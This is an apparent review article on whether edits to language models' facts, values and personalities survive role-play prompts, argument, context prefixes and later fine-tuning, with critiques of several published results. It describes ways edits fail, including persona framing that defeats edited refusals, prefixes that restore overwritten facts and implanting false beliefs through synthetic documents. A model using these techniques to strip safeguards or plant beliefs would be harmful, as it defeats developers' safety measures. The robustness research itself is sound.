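# How well edited character and values in language models survive role-play, adversarial prompting and later fine-tuning

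## What a disposition edit is and what it means for it to last

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on its activations, the intermediate values it computes from the weights and the prompt. Some of a model's behaviour is specific to one question, such as the city it names when asked where the Space Needle is. Dispositions are tendencies that show across many prompts, such as a personality trait, a value, a habit of refusing or a preference for short answers. Developers normally instil them by training the model on many examples. Researchers have also tried disposition edits, which are targeted changes to a model's weights or activations meant to alter a disposition without changing the model's other behaviour.

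Suppose a developer edits an assistant to be agreeable. One user asks it to play a hostile innkeeper in a fantasy game. Another spends twenty messages arguing that its friendliness is fake and that an honest assistant would be blunt. A company downloads the model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on arithmetic problems. Each of these tests whether the edit lasts, and an edit that survives one may well fail another.

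Role-play and argument act through the prompt. The weights stay as the developer left them, and when the conversation ends the pressure ends with it. What differs is the response a developer would want. An assistant should usually play the innkeeper, since the user asked for fiction, whereas an assistant that gives way to the argument has dropped its edited default for someone who never asked for a character. (Attackers mix the two, by wrapping a forbidden request in a persona, so the boundary is not clean.)

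Fine-tuning changes the weights, so any effect it has on the edit carries over into every later conversation. It can weaken an edit even when nobody intends it to. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, fine-tuned edited models on a general instruction dataset in which, by their estimate, about one example in a thousand was a refusal. They count even that small share as pressure against an edit that had removed refusals, so a dataset that is mostly unrelated to an edit may still work against it.

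### Ways of changing a disposition

The best-known editing methods come from work on facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model, recalls a fact. They added noise to the subject of 1,000 factual statements, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored single internal states to see which ones raised it again. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, the feed-forward part of the layers, a pair of weight matrices that processes each token separately, contributed far more than attention, which moves information between tokens.

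Their editing method, ROME, treats the second of those matrices as a store. A vector k, the key, represents the subject. Multiplying k by the matrix W gives a vector v, the value, which encodes properties of that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes k by averaging the activation at the last token of "Space Needle" over texts with different random openings. It then searches for a v that makes "Paris" the likely completion, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Finally it replaces W with a matrix W′ for which W′k = v, and among all such matrices it picks the one that disturbs the other stored pairs least:

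W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C summarises the keys that the layer receives on ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. Multiplying W′ by k cancels the denominator and leaves Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as required.

ROME belongs to the locate-and-edit family, and its main successors also use a key and a value. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that MEMIT has the same objective as ROME but relaxes the equality constraint. MEMIT minimises the squared error over a whole batch of edits, so one calculation can insert many of them. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, describe AlphaEdit as confining the change to directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses.

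*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEND, another method for editing a model's weights. It starts from the gradient, the change that ordinary fine-tuning on one input and its desired output would make. Fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit, so Mitchell and colleagues train small auxiliary networks to turn the raw gradient into a better-targeted one. This is computationally practical because, for one token of one example, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, and the auxiliary networks only have to transform those vectors. The networks are trained to produce edits that carry over to rephrasings without changing answers to unrelated questions. Mitchell and colleagues ask that an edit be reliable (it works on the given input), local (it leaves unrelated inputs alone) and general (it works on rephrasings). These criteria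 all describe the model just after the edit and don't include durability.

To make a steering vector, a researcher averages a model's activations over prompts that elicit a behaviour and subtracts the average over prompts that do not. The result is a direction associated with the behaviour. Glass and colleagues study embedded steering, which writes the change permanently into the weights. Removing or scaling the part of an activation that lies along the direction is a linear operation, so a weight matrix can absorb it, but adding a constant vector is not. Amplification only scales what is already there, so it cannot give a model a character trait that the model does not already show to some degree.

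Hidden-state editing changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights alone. In *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) train a simple classifier at each layer to recognise which personality the activations express. At every generated token, their method checks each layer and, if the classifier does not already detect the target personality, shifts the activation just far enough to reach a chosen probability of the target. The edit works only when this extra code runs, so someone who downloads only the weights does not get it. Later fine-tuning cannot erase the edit, because it is not stored in the weights, but it could change the activations so that classifiers trained on the old model no longer read them correctly.

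Ordinary training is the baseline for all of these. It includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that a model of human preferences scores highly, and character training, which gives the assistant a persona using preference data and text the model writes about itself.

### Why a fact is easier to edit than a trait

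Any question about a fact has to name or describe the fact's subject. When the subject is the Space Needle, ROME takes its key, k, from the last token of the name. An agreeable temperament has to show both when one user complains about a refund and when another wants an opinion on a poem. Those prompts share no phrase, so there is no obvious k.

There is no obvious target value v either. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) makes this point about harmful requests. A factual edit swaps one token or phrase for another, while a safe answer has no fixed wording and depends on the meaning of the whole context. The paper's method, DINM, looks for the layer where the model processes safe and unsafe responses most differently and retrains that layer. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) left ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit out of its comparisons because they use the subject to decide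 where to edit, and harmful prompts often have no clear subject. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) repeats this judgement but credits it to the DINM team, so it adds little independent support. The argument is good only in the sense that it follows from how the methods work, and leaving a method out of a comparison does not show that it fails.

<!-- Correction to the paragraph above: its last sentence contains stray words. It should read: "The argument follows from how the methods work; leaving a method out of a comparison does not show that it fails." -->

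A character trait lacks the specific subject that a factual edit targets, so researchers who edit character tend to supply one. *CounterMoral* (2026) edits moral judgements about named actions. For each ethical framework, it uses MEMIT to insert 300 of these judgements at once into GPT-2 XL. *Editing Personality For Large Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines an edit by a topic and a target trait, so that the model gives, say, a neurotic opinion of Coldplay. *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries* (2025) describes personality as diffuse, unlike a single fact, and edits the model's answers to a set of questions about itself.

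*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) reports more optimistic results, finding that editing can shift a model's moral behaviour globally as well as in single scenarios. The disagreement is about whether edits tied to particular topics, actions or questions produce a tendency that appears on prompts containing none of them. If they do not, the result is only a collection of edited answers, and researchers have no disposition edit whose durability they could test.

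### Reversion, role compliance and breakdown

If the agreeable assistant produces a hostile reply, it may have reverted, meaning that it behaves as it did before the edit even with no persona in the prompt. It may instead be complying with a role, in which case the hostility disappears when the innkeeper persona is removed. A tester can't tell which from a single reply, and has to remove the persona, start a fresh conversation and measure the default behavior again.

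So a model that plays a requested villain has not necessarily lost its edit. How much the role-play matters depends on the purpose of the edit. Ju and colleagues wanted the target personality to appear even when the prompt explicitly asks for a different one, so the hostile innkeeper is a failure by their standard. That standard seems too strict for most personality edits, since an assistant is worse if it cannot act a part. It is about right for an edit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal gives no protection if it disappears whenever the user names a character.

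Breakdown is a different outcome, in which the edit or the training after it damages the model so that it no longer writes coherent text, and the old disposition does not return either. When Mao and colleagues applied MEND to a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights, some of the output was not fluent. Even after they discarded the incoherent cases, the remaining opinions matched the target trait only 29.8% of the time, with three traits to choose from. Glass and colleagues met the same problem in preliminary tests, where amplifying a brevity direction at full strength in every layer produced degenerate text. If a test measures only brevity, a broken model that stops after three words can pass it. Tests of durability therefore need to measure fluency or general ability as well as the trait.

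### The preservation ratio

Glass and colleagues express durability as the share of the edit's effect that remains:

preservation ratio = (score after pressure − score before the edit) / (score after the edit − score before the edit)

In a hypothetical example, the assistant scores 20 for agreeableness before the edit, 80 after it and 50 after fine-tuning on arithmetic. The edit added 60 points and 30 of them remain, so the ratio is 30/60 = 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the whole effect survived, and 0 means the model returned to its unedited behaviour. The ratio is above 1 when the pressure strengthens the edited behaviour, and negative when the pressure moves the model past its starting point, in the direction opposite to the edit.

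The ratio is misleading if the fine-tuning would also change the trait in an unedited model. To correct for this, researchers can put an unedited copy, the control, through the same training. If the control rises from 20 to 35, the arithmetic data (or the polite tone of its worked solutions) accounts for 15 of the 30 remaining points, and the adjusted ratio is (50 − 35)/60 = 0.25. If the control instead fell to 10, the adjusted ratio would be (50 − 10)/60, or about 0.67, which is higher than the raw ratio of 0.5 and would mean that more of the edit had lasted.

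This requires measuring the base model and the edited model, each before and after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues built all four groups for edited facts, though they used the group with fine-tuning alone mainly to check that the training had worked. Because a factual edit either succeeds or fails, they could also count individual losses using the edit flip ratio, the share of initially successful edits that fail after fine-tuning. A trait score is a matter of degree, so it has no such natural unit to count.

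The same calculation works for prompts. Suppose the innkeeper prompt lowers the edited model's score from 80 to 30 and the unedited model's from 20 to 5. The adjusted ratio is (30 − 5)/60, about 0.42, so part of the edit's effect remains during the role-play. If the edited model scores 80 again once the prompt is removed, the edit's effect on default behavior is fully intact, and reporting only the 0.42 would understate how durable the edit is.

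When an edit moves a score only from 20 to 24, ordinary noise of two points can halve or double the apparent effect. Glass and colleagues attribute one of their own low ratios partly to a small denominator of this kind. The control adjustment assumes that training would have moved the edited model as far as it moved the control. This cannot hold near the end of a scale, because a model at 95 out of 100 has no room to gain 15 points.

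### Questionnaires and behaviour

All of this requires a meaningful score to track. The easiest to obtain comes from a personality questionnaire, in which the model rates statements about itself, but it is a weak measure. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models with Internal Activations*, point out that small changes in wording or in the assigned role can shift the result while the model stays the same. A study of role-play has to distinguish the persona a model is performing from whatever disposition it has underneath, and they argue that a questionnaire mixes the two.

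Models' descriptions of themselves are also a poor guide to their behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models self-report questionnaires, then tested them on behavioural tasks adapted from psychology. These included a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether a model abandons its answer to a moral dilemma when the user disagrees. Only about 24% of the associations between a self-reported trait and behaviour on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance.

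Han and colleagues then added a persona prompt that described the model as agreeable. The prompt clearly changed the models' questionnaire answers (a regression coefficient of 3.95, p < .001) but had no detectable effect on how readily they gave in to the user (0.03, p = 0.67). An experimenter who used only the questionnaire would have reported a large change of character.

The result has limits. The largest Qwen model matched the human pattern in 82% of cases, significantly above chance, and the study covered no reasoning models. Human psychology may also be the wrong standard, since a model could have a stable disposition that links traits to actions in some other way. Findings about persona prompts also may not apply to edits. Still, the gap is wide enough that a questionnaire score alone should not count as evidence that an edit has lasted. This is especially true for edits made through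 questions about the model itself, because the questionnaire would test the edit on questions similar to those used to make it.

Ma and colleagues propose reading the trait from internal activations, by locating the model's neutral state between a trait-promoting state and a trait-avoiding one. Their scores change less under rewording. For edited models, though, an internal reading could mislead, because Glass and colleagues found weight edits almost intact in models whose old behaviour had largely returned. They measured behaviour directly, by counting refusals on 100 harmful requests and measuring the length of answers in tokens, though these measures capture little of what people usually mean by personality.

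## Edited facts under challenge and after later fine-tuning

Researchers have tested the durability of edited facts far more often than the durability of edited dispositions, so the results for facts are a useful guide to dispositions. They are only a rough guide, because a character trait has no single subject for an edit to target.

### Arguing with an implanted fact

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of edited facts under challenge. It examines whether a model that repeats an implanted fact also believes it, using a measure called *belief depth*. A fact has high belief depth if the model uses it in tasks that don't mention it, maintains it when someone disputes it, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

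They wrote 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility. The easiest to accept concern events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. A harder grade covers conceivable but false events from before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. "Subtle" facts are false technical claims that sound right, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane from the air. "Egregious" facts, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradict basic knowledge. For each fact, they also wrote several paragraphs describing a world where it is true.

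They then put the facts into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, normally one at a time, by three methods. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts per fact and kept the most effective one. For locate-and-edit, they split each description into single sentences, each with one term to swap for another, and applied AlphaEdit. The third method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on many generated documents that all presuppose the fact. They generated 40,000 documents per fact (news articles, textbook passages, academic papers), mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained with LoRA, which reduces compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights frozen.

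Every test used open-ended questions about the fact, asked first without any pressure. In the warning condition, the system prompt said that the model's recent fine-tuning had contained something false and instructed it to answer from common sense and first principles. In the critique task, the model read a passage that assumed the false fact was true and had to say what was wrong with the passage. In the debate, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions and trying to talk the edited model out of the fact. A judge model marked each answer as closer to the false version or the true one and discarded ambiguous answers.

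Facts implanted by document training mostly persisted. The warning only slightly lowered the model's agreement with them. In the debates, the model often defended the facts with supporting details from the invented world. When asked to criticise a passage, it typically missed the falsehood.

The egregious facts were the exceptions. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether the model "believes" in inverse-cube gravity depends on the test, so a single test can make an edit look more or less successful than it is.

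Prompting looked nearly as effective until the false fact was challenged. A convincing system prompt led the model to use the fact in its code and in rough numerical estimates several steps removed from it. But the model's agreement with the fact fell substantially under the warning, and it often abandoned the fact in debate. The comparison is a little uneven, because a prompted fact is only text in the context window and the warning is more text that contradicts it. But most people use prompting to give a model a persona, so the result matters for character too.

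AlphaEdit did badly even before any challenge. It often implanted one detail of the story without the rest, so its poor scores under challenge are weak evidence of how well a successful AlphaEdit edit would withstand argument. Part of the problem is that some claims, such as the exact vote on the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment, need surrounding context to make sense. AlphaEdit takes its representation of the subject from the subject's last token, where the activation also carries information from earlier in the sentence. The added context makes the representation less specific to the subject. Slocum and colleagues tried many more rewordings of each claim and saw no consistent gain.

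Slocum and colleagues tested whether document training merely teaches the model to play along by telling an unedited model to pretend that the false description was true. The pretending model did well on ordinary questions but poorly once they asked it to scrutinise its own reasoning, whereas the document-trained model continued to do well. This difference is close to the one between role compliance and an edited default. The same control would be easy to run on an edited personality, by challenging both the edited model and an unedited one told to act the part, and comparing the results.

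Document training worked better when the model already found the false claim plausible. The probability that the unedited model gave to the false answer predicted success fairly well, with r² near 0.6 on most measures. In the easiest grade, which covers events after the model's cutoff, the real events were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government, so the unedited model often favoured the false version. The edit therefore contributes less to a high score there than it would to the same score on a false claim about gravity.

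Longer reasoning did not undo the edits either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and lengthened its reasoning in four ways, including asking it to think as if for a full working day. Its agreement with the false facts barely changed. One transcript mentions that recipes commonly call for baking cakes at 350°F but still ends with the implanted 450°F. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model only repeated itself beyond that, so the result doesn't cover models that can reason productively for much longer.

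Models seem to apply an implanted fact beyond direct questions because the training documents are varied. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed but generated them from fewer distinct prompts, the model answered direct questions about the fact just as well but applied it less in indirect ones. However, plain document training also made models bring up the implanted subject in conversations that had little to do with it. Mixing in web pages reduced this, as did starting each document with a marker that the model was not trained to predict, but some of the effect remained.

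A model's activations can indicate that it treats an edited fact as true even when it is easily argued out of that fact. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that separates true from false statements by the activations they produce. Except for the most egregious facts, the probe mostly classed both the prompted and the document-trained facts as true, but the model gave up the prompted facts when challenged.

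A stricter probe looked for any single direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. It caught most of the implanted facts and missed only the most plausible document-trained ones, namely all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues note that the model may still believe the facts the probe caught, since the probe may be detecting quirks of the synthetic documents.

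None of this work involved values, and Slocum and colleagues list normative beliefs among the things they did not test. If a model keeps asserting a false baking temperature when someone argues against it, that is only indirect evidence about whether an edited value, such as a preference for honesty, would also withstand argument.

### Prompts that bring the old fact back

An edit can also fail without anyone arguing against it. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *superficial editing* for edits that pass the usual tests even though the model still gives the original fact in particular contexts. In one example, ROME is used to change the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in Llama 3 8B. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but answers Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President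 of the U.S.?" comes before the same words.

They tried three kinds of prefix: a question like this one, a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, and the old answer repeated many times. On Llama 3 8B, with facts from the CounterFact dataset, AlphaEdit's edits succeeded 100% of the time on the plain prompt. The old answer came back in 72.53% of cases with the Wikipedia summary, 68.18% with the repeated answer and 34.52% with the question. For MEND, which trains auxiliary networks to produce the edit, all three rates were close to 35%. The order of the methods changes from model to model. On Qwen2.5-14B, the Wikipedia prefix reversed MEMIT's edits slightly more often than AlphaEdit's.

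Xie and colleagues built the test set by trying prefixes against ROME, MEMIT and MEND and keeping only the ones that made an edit fail, so these percentages don't measure the share of all edits that revert. The selection inflates the rates for those three methods. AlphaEdit wasn't used to select prefixes, so its high rates show that prefixes found against one method also work against another.

All three prefixes contain the original answer, so the model may also be copying it from the prompt. For example, if a prompt repeats "Apple" ten times and then asks who employs Tim Cook, a model may answer "Apple" simply by copying. A prefix built around a third company would help to distinguish copying from a real return of the old fact.

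Xie and colleagues' explanation is compatible with some copying. They ran an edited model on the plain prompt and on the prompt with the prefix, then transplanted single internal states from the prefixed run into the plain one to see which changed the answer. Two places mattered. At the last token of the subject, in the early layers, the prefix slowed the build-up of the new answer, but the old answer did not overtake it there. The old answer overtook the new one in the later layers, at the last token of the prompt, where certain attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) brought the old answer in.

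Switching off the most prominent of these heads in the ROME-edited Llama model cut the old answer's average probability from 57.17% to 35.58% and raised the new one's from 16.49% to 20.71%. The old answer was still more likely, so the heads account for only part of the effect. This weakness is not very surprising, because ROME rewrites one feed-forward matrix and leaves the attention heads in later layers unchanged. Those heads can still supply the old answer, from other weights or from the prompt itself. An edited personality might have the same weakness, in which case a user could weaken the edit just by quoting the model's earlier replies back to it.

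### Fine-tuning an edited model

Later fine-tuning can remove an edit even when the training data never mentions the edited fact. Cheng and colleagues edited four models, fine-tuned them on other tasks and tested the edits again. Across 254 configurations, they varied the editing method (MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND), the number of edits (100, 1,000 or 10,000), the source of the facts and the type of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned with LoRA, DoRA (a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately) and full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Most of the fine-tuning used commonsense questions, nearly all multiple choice.

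An edit counts as a success under different conditions in the two sources of facts. For zsRE, a question-answering dataset, the new answer must be the model's top choice. For CounterFact it only has to be more probable than the old answer, which is a good deal easier. These are the zsRE success rates that Cheng and colleagues report for 1,000 edits, in per cent:

| Model and method | After editing | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
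|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.10 | 84.53 | 85.31 | 98.74 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.31 | 84.74 | 81.70 | 98.98 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.85 | 43.51 | 45.18 | 81.22 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.13 | 54.52 | 55.11 | 24.74 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.38 | 46.52 | 46.00 | 10.22 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.23 | 50.45 | 51.53 | 24.36 |

In the last row, the success rate fell from 93.23% to 50.45% after LoRA and to 24.36% after full fine-tuning. A proper preservation ratio would subtract the unedited model's score from each number. If that score were zero, the ratios would be 0.54 after LoRA and 0.26 after full fine-tuning. Any higher score would make both smaller, so at most about half the effect survived LoRA and a quarter survived full fine-tuning.

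Full fine-tuning, by contrast, barely affected the MEMIT edits on GPT-J (99.10% before, 98.74% after), while LoRA, supposedly the gentler method, lowered the figure by almost 15 points. Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning removes more edits than LoRA or DoRA. That is true on average, with a mean relative decline of 38.10% on zsRE after full fine-tuning, but the mean combines 4.51% for GPT-J with 74.41% for Llama 2, so a developer could not use it to predict what would happen to a given model.

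The Llama 2 figures may reflect damage as well as lost edits. On CounterFact, Cheng and colleagues report a success rate of 20% for the unedited Llama 2, meaning that it preferred the false answer for one fact in five. After AlphaEdit and full fine-tuning, the rate was 48.00%, 48.60% and 48.46% for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 edits. If the original facts had come back, these rates should have dropped towards 20%, but they are close to the 50% expected from choosing between the two answers at random. With 100 edits, which all succeeded at first, the preservation ratio is (48 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.35. This doesn't necessarily mean that a third of the edit survived, because the model may simply have stopped favouring either answer. Edited Llama 2 models also did worse at the new task, with an average degradation of 37.27% under full fine-tuning against 10.81% under LoRA.

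#### Counting flipped edits

If ten edits stop working after fine-tuning and ten that had failed start working, the overall success rate stays the same. The edit flip ratio instead measures the share of initially successful edits that later fail. If 80 of 100 edits succeed at first and 20 of those 80 fail after fine-tuning, the ratio is 20/80, or 25%. The ratio doesn't count edits that start working only after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues found some of these, which they call emergent. They suggest that edits made in one batch can interfere with each other, so when fine-tuning erases one, another can start working.

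The flip ratio is a sound idea, but its published values don't fit the success rates. The highest ratio in the paper is 25.27%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits on GPT-J after LoRA, where the zsRE success rate fell from 89.81% to 49.97%. If each edit either works or fails, that fall means at least 44% of the working edits stopped working. After DoRA, the same edits have a flip ratio of zero, although their success rate fell by 66 points. For 100 MEMIT edits on CounterFact, the success rate was still 100% after DoRA, so no edit can have flipped, yet the paper reports a ratio of 2%. Perhaps the two measures score partly correct answers differently. Until someone resolves this, the success rates are the better evidence.

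The success rates in the KDD 2026 version also contain errors. The same four numbers for 1,000 MEMIT edits on Llama 2 (51.38, 46.52, 46.00 and 10.22) appear under both zsRE and CounterFact. They probably belong to zsRE, because the CounterFact rates for 100 and 10,000 edits are 100% and 86.96%, and 51.38% would be an odd dip between them. In the table of relative declines, the LoRA and DoRA columns are swapped, and a few cells match neither column of the success table. The minor finding that DoRA removes slightly more edits than LoRA therefore does not hold. Recalculated from the zsRE success rates, the average decline is about 30% for LoRA and 29% for DoRA, a negligible difference.

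Fine-tuning on unrelated data often removes a large share of edits, and the share depends heavily on the model. The success rate of MEND's zsRE edits also fell, for instance from 82.15% to 63.44% on Llama 3.1 after DoRA. On CounterFact, MEND almost never worked even before fine-tuning. In most of the settings compared, training on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset full of named entities, did more harm to edits than training on commonsense questions.

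The models' activations give some idea of why. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved them much further than editing did, and in a direction nearly at right angles to the edit. This suggests that fine-tuning overwhelms the edit rather than reversing it. Edits that later disappeared had also caused smaller shifts initially, although this comparison used only 20 prompts of each type.

### AlphaEdit and the null space

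On Llama 2, AlphaEdit lost far more than MEMIT. With 100 zsRE edits, LoRA took 35.37 points from AlphaEdit and 9.73 from MEMIT. Cheng and colleagues suspect the feature that makes AlphaEdit attractive. Suppose the columns of a matrix K₀ are the keys that a layer receives on text the model already handles. AlphaEdit allows only changes Δ to the weights W for which ΔK₀ ≈ 0, so that

(W + Δ)K₀ ≈ WK₀

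and existing knowledge stays as it was. The edit then works only through the part of the subject's key that points in directions ordinary text hardly uses, the null space of the existing keys. On their account this leaves the edit unprotected. Ordinary fine-tuning text doesn't use those directions, so changes there have no effect on the training loss, and fine-tuning can overwrite the edit at no cost.

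This account is plausible but incomplete. The lack of a penalty explains why fine-tuning doesn't preserve the edit, but not what damages it. Each token's gradient is the product of an error vector and the key, so plain gradient descent changes W only along directions that the keys contain. If fine-tuning text had nothing in the null space, its gradients would not change Δ, and the damage would need another cause. Multiple-choice questions may produce keys unlike those behind K₀. LoRA's added matrices start out partly random, so its updates can change W along unused directions. Or fine-tuning may alter earlier layers, so that the subject produces a different key and no longer triggers the edit. Cheng and colleagues offer the null space as a possible explanation but did not test it against these alternatives.

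The pattern is also uneven. With 1,000 zsRE edits on GPT-J, AlphaEdit scored 84.74% after LoRA and MEMIT scored 84.53%. With 10,000 CounterFact edits on the same model, MEMIT lost 4.76 points and AlphaEdit gained 0.29. MEMIT's apparent stability on Llama 2 is partly due to a low starting point, since only 51.38% of its 1,000 edits had worked before fine-tuning. AlphaEdit does look weaker in the fairer comparison, with 100 edits.

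### Whether edited facts fade faster than learned ones

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget things it learned in pretraining, so a loss of edited facts means little unless it is compared with the loss of pretrained ones. Wen and Zhang (2025) make this comparison in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. From CounterFact, they picked facts that the model already gave with some confidence, then edited 50 and left another 100 unedited as a sample of pretrained knowledge. After fine-tuning, they checked how many facts of each kind the model still gave.

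They edited facts using ROME, MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, and MALMEN, which like MEND uses a trained auxiliary network. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL separately on web text, other facts in the CounterFact format, film review classification, and example instructions with responses. They removed training texts that shared keywords with the tested facts, and stopped each run at a fixed level of performance so that every edited model learned a similar amount.

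Edited facts generally faded faster than pretrained ones. After instruction fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B still gave 37.4% of the facts edited with ROME, compared with 82.4% of pretrained facts. For facts edited by single-layer fine-tuning, the figures were 63.4% and 83.1%. MALMEN seemed to close the gap, at 81.5% for edited facts and 81.7% for pretrained ones.

That last pair of numbers makes MALMEN look better than it is. Editing alone had already cut the pretrained facts from 100% to about 80%, and fine-tuning then changed them very little. The edited facts started at 100% after the edit, and fine-tuning removed almost a fifth of them. Wen and Zhang warn that the similar final figures don't prove the two kinds of fact are equally robust. Unedited models also kept about as many of their pretrained facts after fine-tuning as edited models did. Perhaps a fifth of the pretrained facts were fragile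 enough to be lost after almost any change to the model, and the rest were stable.

The model's confidence in a fact was a poor predictor of how long it would retain that fact. Just after a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the edited answer a probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the right answer to a pretrained fact, yet the edited answer faded faster. A developer could similarly overestimate the durability of a disposition edit that has a very strong effect at first.

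In one example, Wen and Zhang used ROME to change GPT-2 XL's answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, then trained the model on web text. The probability of "Apple" fell from 0.992 to 0.297 after 0.4 of a pass through the data, to 0.126 after 0.8 and to 0.049 after 1.2. The most likely answer became Intel rather than the original answer, Microsoft.

Once an edit had faded, the model usually gave something from the same category as the right answer and seldom the original fact. Cheng and colleagues also saw this. After they edited a model to say that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris, fine-tuning left it answering London, though in another of their cases the original answer returned. So fine-tuning can remove an edit without restoring the original answer, whereas Xie and colleagues brought back the original answer with prefixes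 that contained it. If dispositions behave the same way, an assistant edited to be agreeable could lose that edit in training without returning to its old manner, and a tester who checks only for the old manner could miss the change.

Wen and Zhang explain the gap by how each kind of fact entered the model. Pretraining presents a fact in many phrasings and probably spreads it over many layers, whereas an edit typically puts one phrasing into a few layers. ROME's results may support this explanation. Its edits were among the most fragile after fine-tuning on web text, film reviews and instructions, but they lasted better than the other methods' edits when the training data had the same short format as the edit. Document training also supplies many phrasings, so by this reasoning its facts should last better. However, the challenges that Slocum and colleagues describe all work through the prompt,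 so they don't establish whether those facts would survive later fine-tuning.

### Sparing the edited layers

If an edit is in a few known layers, a developer might protect it by fine-tuning only the other layers. The two fine-tuning studies have conflicting results on whether this works.

Cheng and colleagues report that freezing the edited layers during fine-tuning does not protect the edits. They made 100 AlphaEdit edits on Llama 2 with CounterFact, and 96% succeeded. The success rate was 98% after fine-tuning all layers, 66% after fine-tuning only the edited layers, and 72% after fine-tuning only the unedited ones. With 1,000 edits, the three rates after fine-tuning were 90.55%, 57.80% and 60.30%. Freezing the edited layers seemed to do more harm than training every layer. Their explanation is that when fewer layers are trained, each must change more to learn the same task, which disturbs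 a structure that runs across layers.

The comparison depends on the all-layer figures, which appear to belong to another model. In the main success table, 98.00% and 90.55% are the DoRA results for GPT-2 XL. Llama 2's results are 61.00% and 56.90% with DoRA, and 66.00% and 52.40% with LoRA. With Llama 2's figures, sparing the edited layers protects a few edits, while tuning only the edited layers does about as much damage as tuning all of them. Cheng and colleagues also ran the experiment on GPT-J and describe the same order across their settings, so the claim could still hold for that model, but the evidence doesn't support it for Llama 2.

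Wen and Zhang found that training only the layers after the 40th in GPT-2 XL, which has 48, clearly protected edited facts, which lasted as well as pretrained ones. They also trained windows of just five layers. Edited facts survived least well when the window was centred on the edited layer, while pretrained facts did about equally well wherever the window was.

Both results could be right, because an edit also depends on the key that reaches the edited matrix, and that key is computed by all the earlier layers. The "unedited layers" include those earlier ones, and training them can change the key even if the edited weights stay fixed. Training only the last layers of GPT-2 XL left the edited layer and everything before it unchanged, so the key stayed the same.

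Because this protection trains fewer layers, Wen and Zhang needed more passes through the data to reach the same performance. They note that the approach stops working once edits occupy every layer. A disposition edit written into all of a model's layers would reach that point from the start.

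## Edited personalities when the prompt asks for a different one

Slocum and colleagues challenged edited facts by disputing them. A persona prompt instead asks for a different character, without disputing the edited one. A model that follows instructions well will usually adopt that character, so an edited personality has to compete with the model's training to follow instructions.

### Opinions as a measure of personality

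The task comes from PersonalityEdit, a benchmark Mao and colleagues built to test edits to a model's opinions. It covers neuroticism, extraversion and agreeableness, three of the Big Five personality traits used in psychology. Mao and colleagues chose these three because they are the easiest to tell apart in a short opinion. GPT-4 wrote opinions on 2,000 topics in the style of each trait, guided by narrower facets such as anxiety or excitement-seeking, so that the text would express more than a good or bad mood. For example, it wrote in a neurotic opinion of the French town of Arras that even beautiful places don't always bring happiness.

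Later work reuses two of the benchmark's measures. One is the share of answers that a classifier assigns to the target trait. The other is GPT-4's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well an answer matches a list of adjectives, such as "talkative", "bold" and "cheerful" for extraversion. The reported figure is the rating after the edit minus the rating before it.

Neither measure is ideal. Mao and colleagues also used the classifier to filter the dataset, so its results are not an independent check. It assigns one of the three traits to every text, even text that expresses none of them. GPT-4's adjectives for agreeableness include both "honest" and "dishonest", apparently by mistake.

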